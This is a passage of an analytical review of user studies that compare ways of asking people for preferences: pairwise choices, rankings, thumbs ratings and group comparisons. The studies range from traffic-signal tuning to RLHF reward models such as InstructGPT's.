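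In two follow-up studies, Pommeranz and colleagues found that people's willingness to give detailed answers depended on how familiar they were with an item and what they thought of it, and that people did not want to do extra work that seemed unnecessary. These findings are a reason for caution about the job-offer experiment, in which participants acted out a persona's preferences and had no strong opinions about the persona's job. Someone choosing their own next job might tolerate a longer ranking, or might resent not seeing the alternatives even more than the online workers did.

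### Two experts and the traffic lights of Amsterdam

The second study removed the persona and the time limit. Amsterdam's traffic department uses simulation software to test how the lights at critical intersections should work. The software has many parameters, and traffic varies so much between runs that staff have to repeat each test several times. They cannot try every combination by hand.

Zintgraf and colleagues collected results for 256 parameter settings in one of the city's busiest traffic areas. Each result covered two hours of rush hour, averaged over ten runs, and gave values for eleven objectives that described delays and queues for different directions and kinds of road user. They then removed every setting that was dominated, meaning that another setting did at least as well on all eleven objectives and better on at least one. This left 75 settings. The best of these depends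 on how someone weighs, for example, a shorter queue in one direction against a longer one in another.

Two experts from the city searched these settings using their own judgement. After each answer they could ask for another setting or stop if they were satisfied. One started with pairwise queries and the other with ranking. The researchers left out clustering because it had "performed poorly" in the job-offer experiment, where it was unpopular but reached about the same utility as the other formats. The Amsterdam study therefore provides no evidence on whether experts would like clustering.

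| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First format | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise queries | 22 | 20 |
| Time on pairwise queries | 4:06 | 2:37 |
| Seconds per pairwise query | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| Ranking queries | 8 | 12 |
| Time on ranking queries | 1:43 | 6:14 |
| Seconds per ranking query | 12.9 | 31.2 |
| Preferred format | Ranking | Ranking |

Both experts answered more pairwise than ranking queries before they were satisfied, 42 versus 20 in total. But their total times depended mainly on which format came first. Expert 1 spent 246 seconds on pairwise queries and then 103 on ranking. Expert 2 spent 374 seconds on ranking and then 157 on pairwise queries. Each expert took about 2.4 times as long on the first format as on the second, probably because they were still learning how the tool worked and what the settings offered. After accounting for order, there is no sign that either format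 shortened the whole search.

The same effect distorts the time per query. Ranking queries took Expert 1, who had already practised, only 1.15 times as long as pairwise ones. They took Expert 2, who did the ranking first, four times as long. The geometric mean of the two ratios, which cancels the effect of order if it was equally strong for both experts, is about 2.1, slightly above the range of 1.5 to 1.9 in the job-offer experiment. Both formats were also slower in Amsterdam, as expected with eleven objectives and no clock. By the end of the ranking session, Expert 2 had a list of about 13 settings with 143 values in total, compared with 22 values for a single pair.

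The experts may have answered fewer ranking queries because ranking led them to a good setting sooner, or because each query took more work and they gave up earlier. The stopping rule cannot distinguish between these explanations. The experts saw between a quarter and a third of the 75 settings in the pairwise format, but only about an eighth to a sixth in the ranking format.

Both experts ended up with the same setting when they used ranking, but with different settings when they used pairwise queries. Two people with the same job might well want similar things from an intersection, so the agreement could mean that ranking led them more reliably to what they wanted. Two cases are too few to show this, and the researchers had no access to the experts' true utilities. The results do show that the format can affect the outcome, because at least one expert must have finished the two searches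 with different settings.

Both experts said they found the tool useful, and preferred ranking because it made the settings easier to compare. The researchers had suggested the same reason after the job-offer experiment, and the experts were using their own judgement on a subject they knew well, so their view is better evidence than their number alone would suggest. However, one of the paper's authors worked in the city's signal-control team, so the experts may have been kinder about the tool because it was a colleague's project. That gave them no obvious reason to prefer one format to the other.

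### Later work

Zintgraf and colleagues planned more extensive experiments with real users. They also wanted to study groups of users and ways of choosing more than one new option at a time. Some later research built on their way of modelling utility. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes an algorithm by Roijers, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, and others. The algorithm collects a person's preferences while it is still learning what the available options can achieve. Like the 2018 method, it models the person's utility with a Gaussian process.

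To study how people experience the formats, Chen and colleagues asked 21 Mechanical Turk workers to choose a computer-generated picture of Albert Einstein or Barack Obama for the cover of an educational magazine. The pictures differed in realism and colour vividness, and participants received a written brief describing the balance the magazine wanted. As in the job-offer experiment, they worked towards a goal that someone else had set. They used pairwise queries, a full ranking, a ranking of only the top three pictures, and a new method in which they moved sliders to set minimum and preferred levels for realism and vividness. The study did not include clustering, and participants continued with each method until they were satisfied.

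Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with several statements on a five-point scale, including that a method took a lot of mental effort and that it let them express their preferences fully.

| | Mental effort | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 2.25 | 2.58 |
| Pairwise | 2.75 | 3.20 |
| Top-three ranking | 3.00 | 3.58 |
| Sliders | 3.75 | 4.25 |

Full ranking came out as the least demanding method and also the least expressive, so the pattern from 2018 did not recur. Chen and colleagues tested the sliders against each of the other methods but report no test of ranking against pairwise queries, so the half-point gap in effort between those two could be chance. Strangely, people also found it easier to rank all the pictures than only the top three.

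Differences in the interface could explain part of the contrast with 2018. In the magazine study, participants typed the numbers of the pictures in order, separated by commas, and then received new pictures to rank, rather than building one list over the whole session. If people in the job-offer experiment liked ranking because they could place each new option among the earlier ones, participants in the magazine study had much less reason to like it. The effort may have been low because each picture came with its scores for realism and vividness, so a person with a clear brief could order the pictures largely by reading the scores. Chen and colleagues also did not ask participants which method they preferred, so their study is not evidence for or against the preference for ranking.

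The two lines of research agree more closely on the quality of the final choice. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues had a medical expert plan radiation treatment for three past cases of cervical cancer, with up to 30 minutes per case. The expert had to balance the dose to the tumour against the doses to five healthy parts of the body. On a scale where 1 means as good as the plan clinicians had approved, the expert's plans averaged 0.82 with full ranking, 0.80 with pairwise queries and 1.11 with the sliders. Ranking and pairwise queries again led to almost equally good results, though a test with one expert cannot settle the matter.

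## Judging one item or choosing between two: the 2021 study

The 2018 studies compared different kinds of relative answer, so they could not show whether choosing between two options is easier than judging one alone. Koppol and colleagues tested this in 2021 as part of a wider comparison of ways to teach a machine. They recruited paid participants online and kept the answers of 144, half of whom worked on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on captioning images. Each person answered five questions with each of four teaching methods, after instructions, an example of a good answer and some practice.

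### Four ways to teach a machine

Koppol and colleagues divide teaching methods into four families. In showing, the person demonstrates what to do. In categorizing, they give a single item a label, a reward or a punishment. In sorting, they choose between two items or rank several. In evaluating, they pick out or correct part of what the machine proposes. The study used a simple version of each.

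| Method | Lunar lander | Image captioning |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the lander with the keyboard | Type a caption |
| Categorizing | Thumbs up or down for one video of a landing | Thumbs up or down for one caption |
| Sorting | Choose the better of two videos | Choose the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best stretch of one video with a slider | Mark the parts of the image that best justify a caption |

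Every sorting question in this study was therefore a pairwise query, and nobody ranked three or more items. Categorizing required only the simplest kind of absolute answer.

The classification uses four quantities: how much material the person sees, how much they supply, at how many points they can step in, and how many different answers they could give. If a landing has ten steps and the pilot has four possible actions at each, there are 4¹⁰ possible demonstrations, over a million. If the person can mark any selection of the ten steps as good, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answers, but a slider that marks one unbroken stretch allows only 55. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating has two possible answers, as does a pairwise query.

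Koppol and colleagues expected questions to become harder as the number of possible answers and the size of the answer grew. Showing was an exception, because it allows the most answers, yet participants found it among the easiest methods. The researchers suggest that people take shortcuts: a pilot does not consider every possible flight, and someone writing a caption does not consider every word they know. The number of possible answers is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how much a system could learn from an answer, but it does not reliably predict how hard the answer is to give.

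Showing may also have been easy because it took only some key presses or a typed word. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares preference questions with a more physical kind of demonstration, in which people correct a robot by moving it with their hands. Physical demand on the NASA-TLX averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the demonstrations, and overall workload was also lower for the questions. The comparison is rough because the figures come from two separate groups of 12 people, one of them from an earlier study. But the gap in physical demand is large, probably because moving a robot is more tiring than pressing keys.

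### Pairwise queries compared with thumbs up or down

Koppol and colleagues count the same number of possible answers for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating as for a pairwise query. Participants still experienced the two differently, and the differences depended on the task.

| Measure | Lunar lander | Image captioning |
|---|---|---|
| Reported mental effort | Higher for pairwise | No significant difference |
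| Time per query | Longer for pairwise | No significant difference |
| Confidence in each answer | Lower for pairwise | Lower for pairwise |
| Needless complexity | No significant difference | Higher for pairwise |
| Frustration | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Ease of use | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Place in the final ranking | Pairwise above categorizing | Categorizing above pairwise |

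The second video is a likely reason for the extra time and effort in the lander task, since a person has to watch two landings and remember enough of one to compare it with the other. In the captioning task, the second option added only one word to an image the person was already looking at. This would explain why time and effort differed only where the second option took more work to inspect, but the study did not test the explanation because it did not vary the length of the items within a task.

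The lower confidence may partly reflect which items people saw. The researchers made the landings by hand, with equal numbers of successes and failures. If they paired the videos at random, about half the pairs would have contained two successes or two failures. A crash clearly deserves a thumbs down, but choosing the better of two crashes is much harder. It was reasonable to feel unsure about such a pair, and a system might still learn something from the answer that it could not learn from two thumbs down.

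Some of these differences have stronger statistical evidence than others. Four methods make six pairs, so for the questionnaire answers the researchers divided the usual 5% threshold by six, which gives about 0.0083. The p-value for the difference in needless complexity was just under 0.00785, and for mental effort in the lander task it was under 0.006. The correction accounts for the six pairs within each measure but not for the nine measures in each task, so the complexity result in particular could be a chance finding. The lower confidence in pairwise answers is more convincing because it appeared in both groups. The paper also appears to contain a misprint. The overall test statistics it reports for mental effort are practically zero, which would normally mean no difference, but the text treats them as highly significant, so they are probably p-values in the wrong place.

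Evaluating did much worse than either. In both tasks, participants rated it more effortful, frustrating and needlessly complex, and harder to use, than every other method, and it took the longest. It was clearly last on every subjective measure except confidence in individual answers, where it did not differ significantly from pairwise queries.

The study's evaluating questions were awkward, though. Participants who watched a crash had to find its best stretch, and those who thought a caption was wrong still had to mark the parts of the image that best justified it. The results are therefore weaker evidence against asking people to mark part of an item when the question is more natural, such as which word in a sentence is wrong.

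### Preferring the harder question

At the end, participants ranked the four methods in order of which they would prefer to use. Koppol and colleagues combined these rankings using a Condorcet method, which derives every pair of methods from the rankings and decides each pair by which method more people ranked higher.

| Place | Lunar lander | Image captioning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Showing | Categorizing |
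| 2 | Sorting (pairwise) | Sorting (pairwise) |
| 3 | Categorizing | Showing |
| 4 | Evaluating | Evaluating |

In the lander task, people preferred pairwise queries to thumbs, even though pairwise queries took longer, felt harder and left them less sure of their answers. People in the 2018 study also preferred a format that wasn't the easiest, ranking. But in the captioning task, people preferred the thumbs, which were also easier.

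The paper does not report the size of the majorities or test them for significance. With 72 people in each task, a split of 37 to 35 is a majority, but a two-sided sign test would need a split of about 45 to 27 to reach the 5% level. The reversal between pairwise queries and thumbs could therefore be due to a few people. Even a near tie in the lander task would be interesting, though, because three other measures favoured the thumbs, and people choosing on ease alone should have preferred them too.

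Koppol and colleagues do not explain why the order changed, and leave the influence of the task to future research. A thumbs up or down may be too coarse for judging a landing. A craft that lands gently just outside the flags and one that crashes both get a thumbs down, while a pairwise query lets the person say that the first was better. This would matter less for one-word captions, because most either fit the image or do not. Enjoyment may also matter, since flying the lander is a small video game. That could explain why showing came first in that task and only third when it meant typing a word. The participants were paid volunteers in a short online session, and someone who had to land the craft 500 times might rank thumbs up or down first.

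### Why reaction times disagreed with reported effort

Participants' reaction times to the pink circle contradicted what they reported. Slower reactions should mean a heavier mental load, but in the captioning task people reacted significantly faster during evaluating, which they called the hardest method, than during any other method. In the lander task, the only significant difference was that people reacted more slowly during showing than during categorizing, although they did not report showing as harder.

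The researchers offer two explanations. Unknown factors may affect how much effort people feel, or the extra chances to respond to the circle during longer questions may have distorted the reaction times. They do not explain how the extra chances would make reactions faster, but an invented example shows one way. Suppose someone takes 1.2 seconds to notice the circle while studying an image, and 0.6 seconds while marking squares after making up their mind. A quick thumbs question consists almost entirely of studying, so its average is close to 1.2 seconds. If the circle appears equally often in both phases of a marking question, the average is 0.9 seconds, even though studying the image was just as demanding.

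That account fits the captioning task, where evaluating took much longer than any other method. It fits the lander task less well. Evaluating was also the slowest method there, but reactions were not significantly faster with it. The two methods whose reaction times differed, showing and categorizing, took about equally long.

A better explanation for the lander result is that participants' hands were busy. They flew the craft with the keyboard and also had to press a key for the circle, so they may have noticed the circle in time but reacted late. *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations* (Esmaeili Bijarsari, 2021) reviews secondary tasks in research on learning. It describes an older classification that avoids this problem by requiring the two tasks to compete for mental resources but not for the senses or movement. The circle task probably competed for both senses and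 movement, since participants also had to look away from the lander to check the circle's colour. The review adds that participants may trade one task off against the other unless the instructions state which has priority, and that most researchers build a new secondary task for each study without validating it.

The reaction times, an objective measure, are therefore too ambiguous to overturn what people said about their effort. But they also don't support the conclusion that evaluating causes the most mental load, so that conclusion depends on what people reported.

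In the 2021 study, people took longer over the methods they found demanding, but this is not a general rule either. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), participants watched videos of an assistive robot and gave feedback in their own words, by speech or in writing. This took about two minutes longer than filling in a questionnaire, yet they reported less mental and physical demand. They also found it less of a burden than comparing every possible pair of robot settings, which is an unusually laborious way to use pairwise queries.

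### Confidence and the quality of the answers

Koppol and colleagues wanted to know how the experience of teaching might affect the data people provide, but they did not report how many answers were correct, and no machine learned from the answers. However, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, credit the 2021 study with finding that high mental load and low usability harm data quality, which Koppol and colleagues only raised as a possibility.

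Shahriari and colleagues did measure the quality of feedback. Their 136 participants had half an hour to check descriptions of up to 100 short video clips. Each person used one of four methods: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, replacing them, or writing freely. Marking wrong words, which is similar to evaluating but more natural, took significantly longer than answering yes or no but did not produce significantly better feedback. Free text scored highest overall but fell below marking and replacing in the last quarter of the session, probably because participants were tired or bored. Participants in the 2021 study answered only 20 questions, which left little time for such a decline.

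The quality score somewhat favours detailed methods. A yes-or-no answer could score only 0 or 1, while a free-text answer could score above 1 by adding correct details. When the researchers trained two models on the feedback, yes-or-no answers led to solid accuracy with much less human time. However, the test used only ten clips, so a single clip changed a model's accuracy by ten percentage points.

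Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022) compared the two formats more directly in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, using a real robot that was learning cup-and-ball, the game of catching a ball on a string in a cup. Some users rated each attempt with stars, and others chose between two attempts. The users' experience did not differ significantly, but the robot learned faster from the pairwise choices. The two versions used different learning algorithms, which could have caused the difference, so the researchers ran a follow-up study. They concluded that the difference came from how well people gave each kind of feedback. If so, a format can produce better answers without improving the user's experience, and the lower confidence people reported in their pairwise answers in the 2021 study doesn't prove that those answers were worse.

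### One item in one of two classes

A thumbs up or down puts an item into one of two groups, and participants found this easy in both tasks. This does not show that clustering queries are easy, because participants judged one item at a time. They never had to keep a whole set in view, decide where one group should end and the next begin, or move an earlier item because of a new one. The result is therefore compatible with clustering being unpopular in 2018.

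The tasks also had fairly clear standards, unlike questions of personal taste. A good landing ends upright between the flags, and a good caption describes the image. If Ana sees offer C by itself, with 45 thousand euros and four days at home, a thumbs up means that it is good enough, but she may not know what is good enough until she has seen other offers. Her standard may also shift as she sees more of them. Koppol and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's rewards were too generous and their ratings changed over time. Ana can choose between C and D without deciding what is good enough, so the thumbs could have a smaller advantage in ease for job offers than they had for spacecraft.

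## Comparing groups and ranking answers in training from human feedback

Training a machine on people's answers usually takes far more than the 20 questions that each participant answered in the 2021 study. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward, so someone normally has to write a formula for the reward. Nobody has a good formula for a graceful walk or a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with people's judgements. People compare examples of the program's behaviour, and their choices train a second program, the reward model, to give each example a number. The first program then learns to behave in ways that score highly. The reward model is an estimate of a utility function, like the 2018 system's model of Ana, and it usually relies on a similar formula:

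P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward model's number. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A.

RLHF usually asks people which of two behaviours they prefer, and a person may have to answer more than 700 of these pairwise queries to teach a simulated robot to walk forward. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure as a reason to let people compare whole groups of behaviours. Developers of language models have more often asked people to rank several answers. Both methods derive many pairwise preferences from one query. The preferences derived from a ranking follow from the person's answer, but some of those derived from a group comparison may be false even if the person made no mistake.

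### An interface for comparing groups of behaviours

Kompatscher and colleagues' system starts with a batch of short videos of a simulated robot. It measures how similar the movements are, allowing for differences in speed, then merges similar ones into small groups and these into larger ones. The left half of the screen shows the resulting tree as a ring. The person can click an inner segment to select one behaviour, or click further out to select a whole group. The right half plays the videos of two selected groups, and the person says which group is closer to what they want.

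The software forms the groups, as some recommender systems do with films, but before answering, the person can remove a video, add one or move one to another group. They can also choose which groups to compare. Coloured lines inside the ring show the comparisons they have already made, and grey lines show suggestions for the next one.

The groups are useful only if similar movements are also similarly good, and they may not be, since two robots may take nearly identical steps until one falls over. The researchers checked ten cases in which they knew the true reward. Rewards varied significantly less within the tree's groups than within groups formed on two common kinds of flat map, PCA and t-SNE. In an earlier tool by Zhang and colleagues, people grouped points by drawing a loop around them on a t-SNE map. Kompatscher and colleagues note that nobody had evaluated that tool with real users.

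To suggest comparisons, the system trains three reward models from different starting points and looks for disagreement between them. It scores two groups as

s = v_between / (r × v_within + ε),

where v_between is the average disagreement about pairs with one member from each group, v_within is the average disagreement about pairs inside a group, r is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose v_between is 0.8 and v_within is 0.3. Groups of four and three then score 0.8 / (1.33 × 0.3) = 2.0, while groups of six and two score only 0.9. The rule therefore favours groups of similar size that the models find hard to compare with each other but easy to compare within themselves.

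### Four pairs or twelve

One answer comparing groups of sizes m and n can yield m × n derived pairs, one for each way of taking a member from each group. Zhang and colleagues' tool used all of them. When Kompatscher and colleagues did the same, their robots often got stuck in local optima, behaviours that are better than any similar ones but far from the best possible. They therefore sample only max(m, n) pairs, enough for every behaviour to appear at least once. They attribute the poor results from using all pairs to overfitting, in which a model fits its particular examples too closely, but give no figures for that test.

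In an invented example, the robots in the first group walk 9, 8, 7 and 3 metres, and those in the second walk 5, 4 and 2 metres. Someone who prefers longer walks correctly says that the first group is better. The full set has 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, and two are false because the robot that walked 3 metres did not do better than those that walked 5 and 4. The sampling rule keeps max(4, 3) = 4 pairs, for example 9 over 5, 8 over 4, 7 over 2 and 3 over 4, and the last of these is false.

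Sampling reduces how much one answer counts, but it does not make the pairs more accurate on average. If the system is equally likely to draw any of the twelve pairs, one in six will still be false. With two groups of eight, the sampling rule turns a single click into eight pairs. The full set would contain 64, and the reward model would treat each one as a separate piece of evidence.

However, editing the groups can remove the false pairs. If the person moves the 3-metre robot to the second group, the first group contains 9, 8 and 7 and the second contains 5, 4, 3 and 2, so all twelve pairs are true. Editing takes more work, because the person has to inspect each group's members and not just form an overall impression. A quick answer about two roughly sorted groups produces just as many pairs as a careful one.

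### The simulated users

Kompatscher and colleagues first tested the idea with simulated users on six tasks. They trained five robots or other agents per task with each method and scored the results with the true reward, which was hidden from the reward model. The pairwise user compared the two behaviours for which the three reward models' predictions differed most. The suggested-groups user compared groups with the highest score s, limited to eight behaviours per group. The interactive user chose its own groups. All three users made random errors when judging behaviours. The two group users preferred the group with the higher average and skipped comparisons in which the groups overlapped too much.

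| Average final reward | Pairwise | Suggested groups | Interactive groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
| HalfCheetah | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |
| Reacher (closer to zero is better) | −280 | −239 | −202 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 | 18,363 | 18,259 |
| GridWorld | 762 | 712 | 770 |

Interactive groups beat pairwise queries in every task. In MountainCar and GridWorld, the two simplest, the gain was only about 1%. The gain was much larger in the three walking and hopping tasks, but results also varied much more between runs. In HalfCheetah, the standard deviation across the five interactive runs was 1,583, more than the average.

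Because the tasks use different reward scales, the researchers normalized the rewards before combining them. They report that the interactive version scored 69.34% above pairwise queries, a significant difference (p = 0.009), and that suggested groups scored 41.3% above pairwise queries, which was not significant. These percentages are hard to interpret because zero on the normalized scale marks the lower quartile of the results, not an absence of reward. The researchers also put the interactive version 28.04% above suggested groups, which is exactly 69.34 minus 41.3. Ordinary percentages would not subtract this way, so the 69.34% figure may be a difference of about 0.69 on the normalized scale rather than a 69% increase in reward.

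The group methods also had more data. Pairwise queries produced 400 pairs on average, interactive groups 690 and suggested groups 1,209. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore gave every method the same number of derived pairs.

| Normalized reward with equal numbers of pairs | Average |
|---|---|
| Interactive groups | 0.920 |
| Pairwise | 0.582 |
| Suggested groups | −0.003 |

Without exploration, group comparisons now did significantly worse than pairwise queries (p = 0.035). A likely reason is that the pairs derived from groups overlap. In the first experiment, suggested groups yielded about three pairs for every pair from the pairwise method. At a similar rate, 400 derived pairs would come from only about 130 separate judgements. A derived pair is therefore probably worth less than one that someone judged directly.

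Interactive groups still came first, but their lead over pairwise queries was no longer significant (p = 0.078). The pairs from interactive groups also overlapped, so something else must explain their success, most likely the choice of comparisons. Kompatscher and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to learn about many degrees of success. If people only say that standing is better than lying down, the robot will learn to stand still. The robot also needs to learn that crawling forward is better than lying still.

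But the simulated interactive user had an unfair advantage in finding such comparisons. It chose groups by their true average rewards, so its comparisons ran evenly from the worst behaviours to the best. The other two had to rely on disagreement between reward models that were still learning. The researchers justify using the true rewards by saying that a person exploring the videos can see how good the behaviours are. People can tell a fall from a stride, but they can't see the average reward of every group, and looking through the groups takes time that the simulation did not count.

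The pairwise method may also have suffered from its rule for choosing pairs, since asking about the most uncertain image barely helped in Brochu and colleagues' picture search. A fairer test, which the simulation did not include, would let a simulated pairwise user also use the true rewards to choose pairs. If that user performed as well as the interactive one, the benefit would come from choosing what to compare, not from comparing groups.

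Groups did have one advantage that does not depend on selection. Simulated users made slightly fewer mistakes with groups than with pairs, because random errors partly cancel out in an average. Suppose each judgement of a behaviour has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the true difference between two behaviours is also 1. Someone comparing the two will choose the worse one about 24% of the time. Someone comparing a group of four with a group of three, whose true averages differ by 1, will choose the worse group about 10% of the time. This assumes that people judge every video independently and average the results. They may not do so when fifteen small robots are moving on the screen at once.

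### Ten experts and a hopping robot

Kompatscher and colleagues recruited ten experts with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning for their user study. Each used both tools, in counterbalanced order, to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After half an hour of training, they gave feedback with each tool in seven three-minute rounds. Between rounds, the system retrained the robot and produced new videos.

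The researchers told the experts to prefer robots that moved further to the right, with height as a tiebreaker, rather than express their own tastes. This gave the researchers a correct answer to check against, as the persona had in the job-offer experiment, and left less room for interpretation. They also asked participants to follow the system's suggestions about two-thirds of the time when using the group tool.

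| | Pairwise | Interactive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Derived pairs in 21 minutes | baseline | 86.7% more |
| Pairs that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |
| Rated efficiency | lower | higher |
| Rated usefulness | lower | higher |
| Rated ease of use | higher | lower |

Nine of the ten experts produced more pairs with the group tool. If the tools were equally productive, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time (two-sided sign test), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The group tool's lower error rate adds slightly to the gain. In the time experts took to produce 100 pairs with the pairwise tool, about 87 of them correct, they would have produced about 187 with the group tool, 167 of them correct.

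The 86.7% increase was in pairs rather than answers. If a typical group comparison yielded three pairs, the experts answered only about 62 group queries in the time they needed for 100 pairwise ones. The gain also depends on the sampling rule. If the researchers had kept all m × n pairs, the gain would have looked much larger for the same number of clicks, even though their own trials suggested that the robots would have learned less. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of efficiency, and the quality of the trained robot is a better one.

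On that measure, the group tool looked better, but the evidence is weak. It produced the better robot for seven of the ten experts. By a sign test, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. One robot scored over 2,500, which accounts for about a quarter of the group tool's average. Kompatscher and colleagues say the sample is too small to claim statistical significance.

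The researchers asked for ratings on a five-point scale but did not include a workload scale such as the NASA-TLX. The evidence on perceived effort comes from the interviews. One expert, whose robot scored highest, called the pairwise tool "less cognitively demanding" and the group tool "more cognitively demanding". Another found the pairwise tool more efficient because it offered only three options. Most comments favoured the group tool, for reasons other than effort. Nine experts felt they had more control with it, and seven were dissatisfied with how little control the pairwise tool gave them. One described pairwise queries as slightly boring and repetitive.

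Kompatscher and colleagues conclude that their tool takes more cognitive effort to use. Shi, who co-wrote that 2025 study, says in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) that the tool reduces cognitive load by showing people their earlier comparisons. The study's interviews do not support this claim. The coloured lines may well save people from remembering what they have compared, but the tool as a whole still takes more effort.

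As in the 2018 studies, people rated a more demanding tool favourably and praised the control it gave them. But the group tool also had the overview, the history of earlier choices and the freedom to choose what to compare, all of which a designer could offer with pairwise queries. The study therefore supports the interface as a whole, not group comparisons in particular. The participants were also specialists with half an hour of practice. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend the tool for trained, attentive users and batches of fewer than 200 behaviours, and doubt that the ring would suit a language model's huge range of behaviour.

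### Ranking the answers of a language model

People who label language-model answers have to read each one, so they cannot judge eight at a glance. Once they have read several answers to the same question, asking them to rank those answers makes further use of that reading. OpenAI asked for rankings when training InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method led to ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and a language model learned from them. The contractors then ranked answers from the model, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, the language model learned by reinforcement to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

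For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The training set had about 33,000 prompts, so the rankings produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs if there were no ties. Ouyang and colleagues chose rankings to collect comparisons faster, but they did not measure whether ranking was faster than pairwise queries.

At first, shuffling all these pairs into one large dataset caused a problem. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so during a single pass through the data the reward model adjusted itself to the same answer eight times. It overfitted, learning the details of particular answers instead of what makes answers good in general. The researchers solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging over them:

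loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log P(better over worse),

where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking and P is the formula at the beginning of this section. The loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. The reward model now made one combined adjustment per ranking, and it predicted people's choices on new prompts much better. Training was also cheaper, since the model had to process each of the nine answers only once and not again for every pair.

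Averaging also stops long rankings from dominating. Without it, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a prompt with more answers would influence the model more just because it generates more pairs. A ranking of nine answers would count six times as much as a ranking of four. With averaging, both have the same total weight, although the longer one takes more work and probably contains more information.

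Pairs from one answer are not independent. To account for this, Ouyang and colleagues kept every pair but reduced its weight when training InstructGPT, while Kompatscher and colleagues' robot tool discarded most pairs and gave the rest full weight. For the groups of four and three, InstructGPT's method would keep all twelve pairs and give each a weight of one twelfth. That might have prevented the overfitting in the robot tasks, but it would not have corrected the two false pairs.

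Neither method turns a ranking into independent judgements. Averaging limits the damage from one misplaced answer but cannot reveal the mistake, whereas asking a second person to rank the same answers could.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors whose rankings trained the model agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. For comparison, they cite an earlier study of text summaries in which researchers agreed 73% of the time. These similar rates suggest that ranking did not make people's judgements unusually inconsistent, but the two studies used different tasks and people, and no contractor judged the same answers in both formats.

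The workflow also makes it hard to isolate the effort of ranking. Before ranking, contractors rated every answer from 1 to 7 and completed a checklist of possible faults, such as harmful advice. They had therefore already read each answer carefully and could order most of them by their ratings. The instructions encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. Ranking under these conditions should be easier than ranking nine unread texts, but the whole task is much longer than choosing the better of two.

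### Ranking compared with pairwise labelling

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, written in 2022 and published in 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The analysis covered 360 online participants. Half worked on automatic summaries of news articles and half on the colours of photographs, and each person used one of six interfaces. These included a pairwise query that allowed ties, a ranking without ties, a ranking with ties, and a ranking in which people could leave gaps to show how much better one option was than the next. After each answer, the system generated new options based on what it had learned. Participants could stop when they were satisfied, after at least four rounds.

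Ranking with ties took significantly longer per query than choosing between two options in both tasks. For summaries, neither the time per item (query time divided by the number of options) nor the number of rounds differed significantly (p = 0.70 and p = 0.51). People who ranked summaries probably spent longer on the whole task, since each round took longer and they did not need clearly fewer rounds. For photographs, the paper's text reports no significant difference in time per item or number of rounds, but its table of statistics lists significant differences in both.

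The extra time may have been worthwhile. Participants who ranked summaries with ties gave an average satisfaction score of 73.7 out of 100, significantly higher than the 63.8 from those who answered pairwise queries. The score combined four questions about the final result and whether the system had improved it in response to feedback. None asked about workload, so people may have been more satisfied because ranking produced better summaries, not because they liked ranking.

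People who had to produce a strict ranking ticked "I don't know" more often than those who could rank two options equally, which suggests that some of the difficulty of ranking comes from having to separate options that seem equally good. Ou and colleagues also found that people expressed more ties in rankings than in pairwise queries, but this is partly because a list of four options contains six pairs that could tie, while a pairwise query contains only one.

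The time results need some caution because the filter for careless answers may not have worked equally well for every format. The researchers collected data from 635 people and excluded 275, some of them for answering too quickly. The minimum time per round was three seconds for summaries and one second for photographs, whatever the interface. A ranking takes longer to fill in, even at random, so a careless person would find it easier to meet the minimum with that format.

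*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* shows how much time reading can take. People took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long answers to difficult questions, and only 455 seconds when they also marked the good and bad passages. A language model then rewrote the passages they disliked, and each rewrite gave another pair, so one item yielded 10.4 pairs on average.

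The study did not include ranking, but its times allow a rough estimate of how long ranking would take. If most of the 419 seconds went into reading, and each further answer took as long to read, ranking four answers would take about 14 minutes plus the time needed to order them. That is around 140 seconds for each of the six pairs, a third of the time for a pair judged alone. But the labeller's attention might decline over those 14 minutes. If training averages the six pairs, as it did for InstructGPT's reward model, the ranking also has no more total weight than a single pairwise answer, which takes about half as long.

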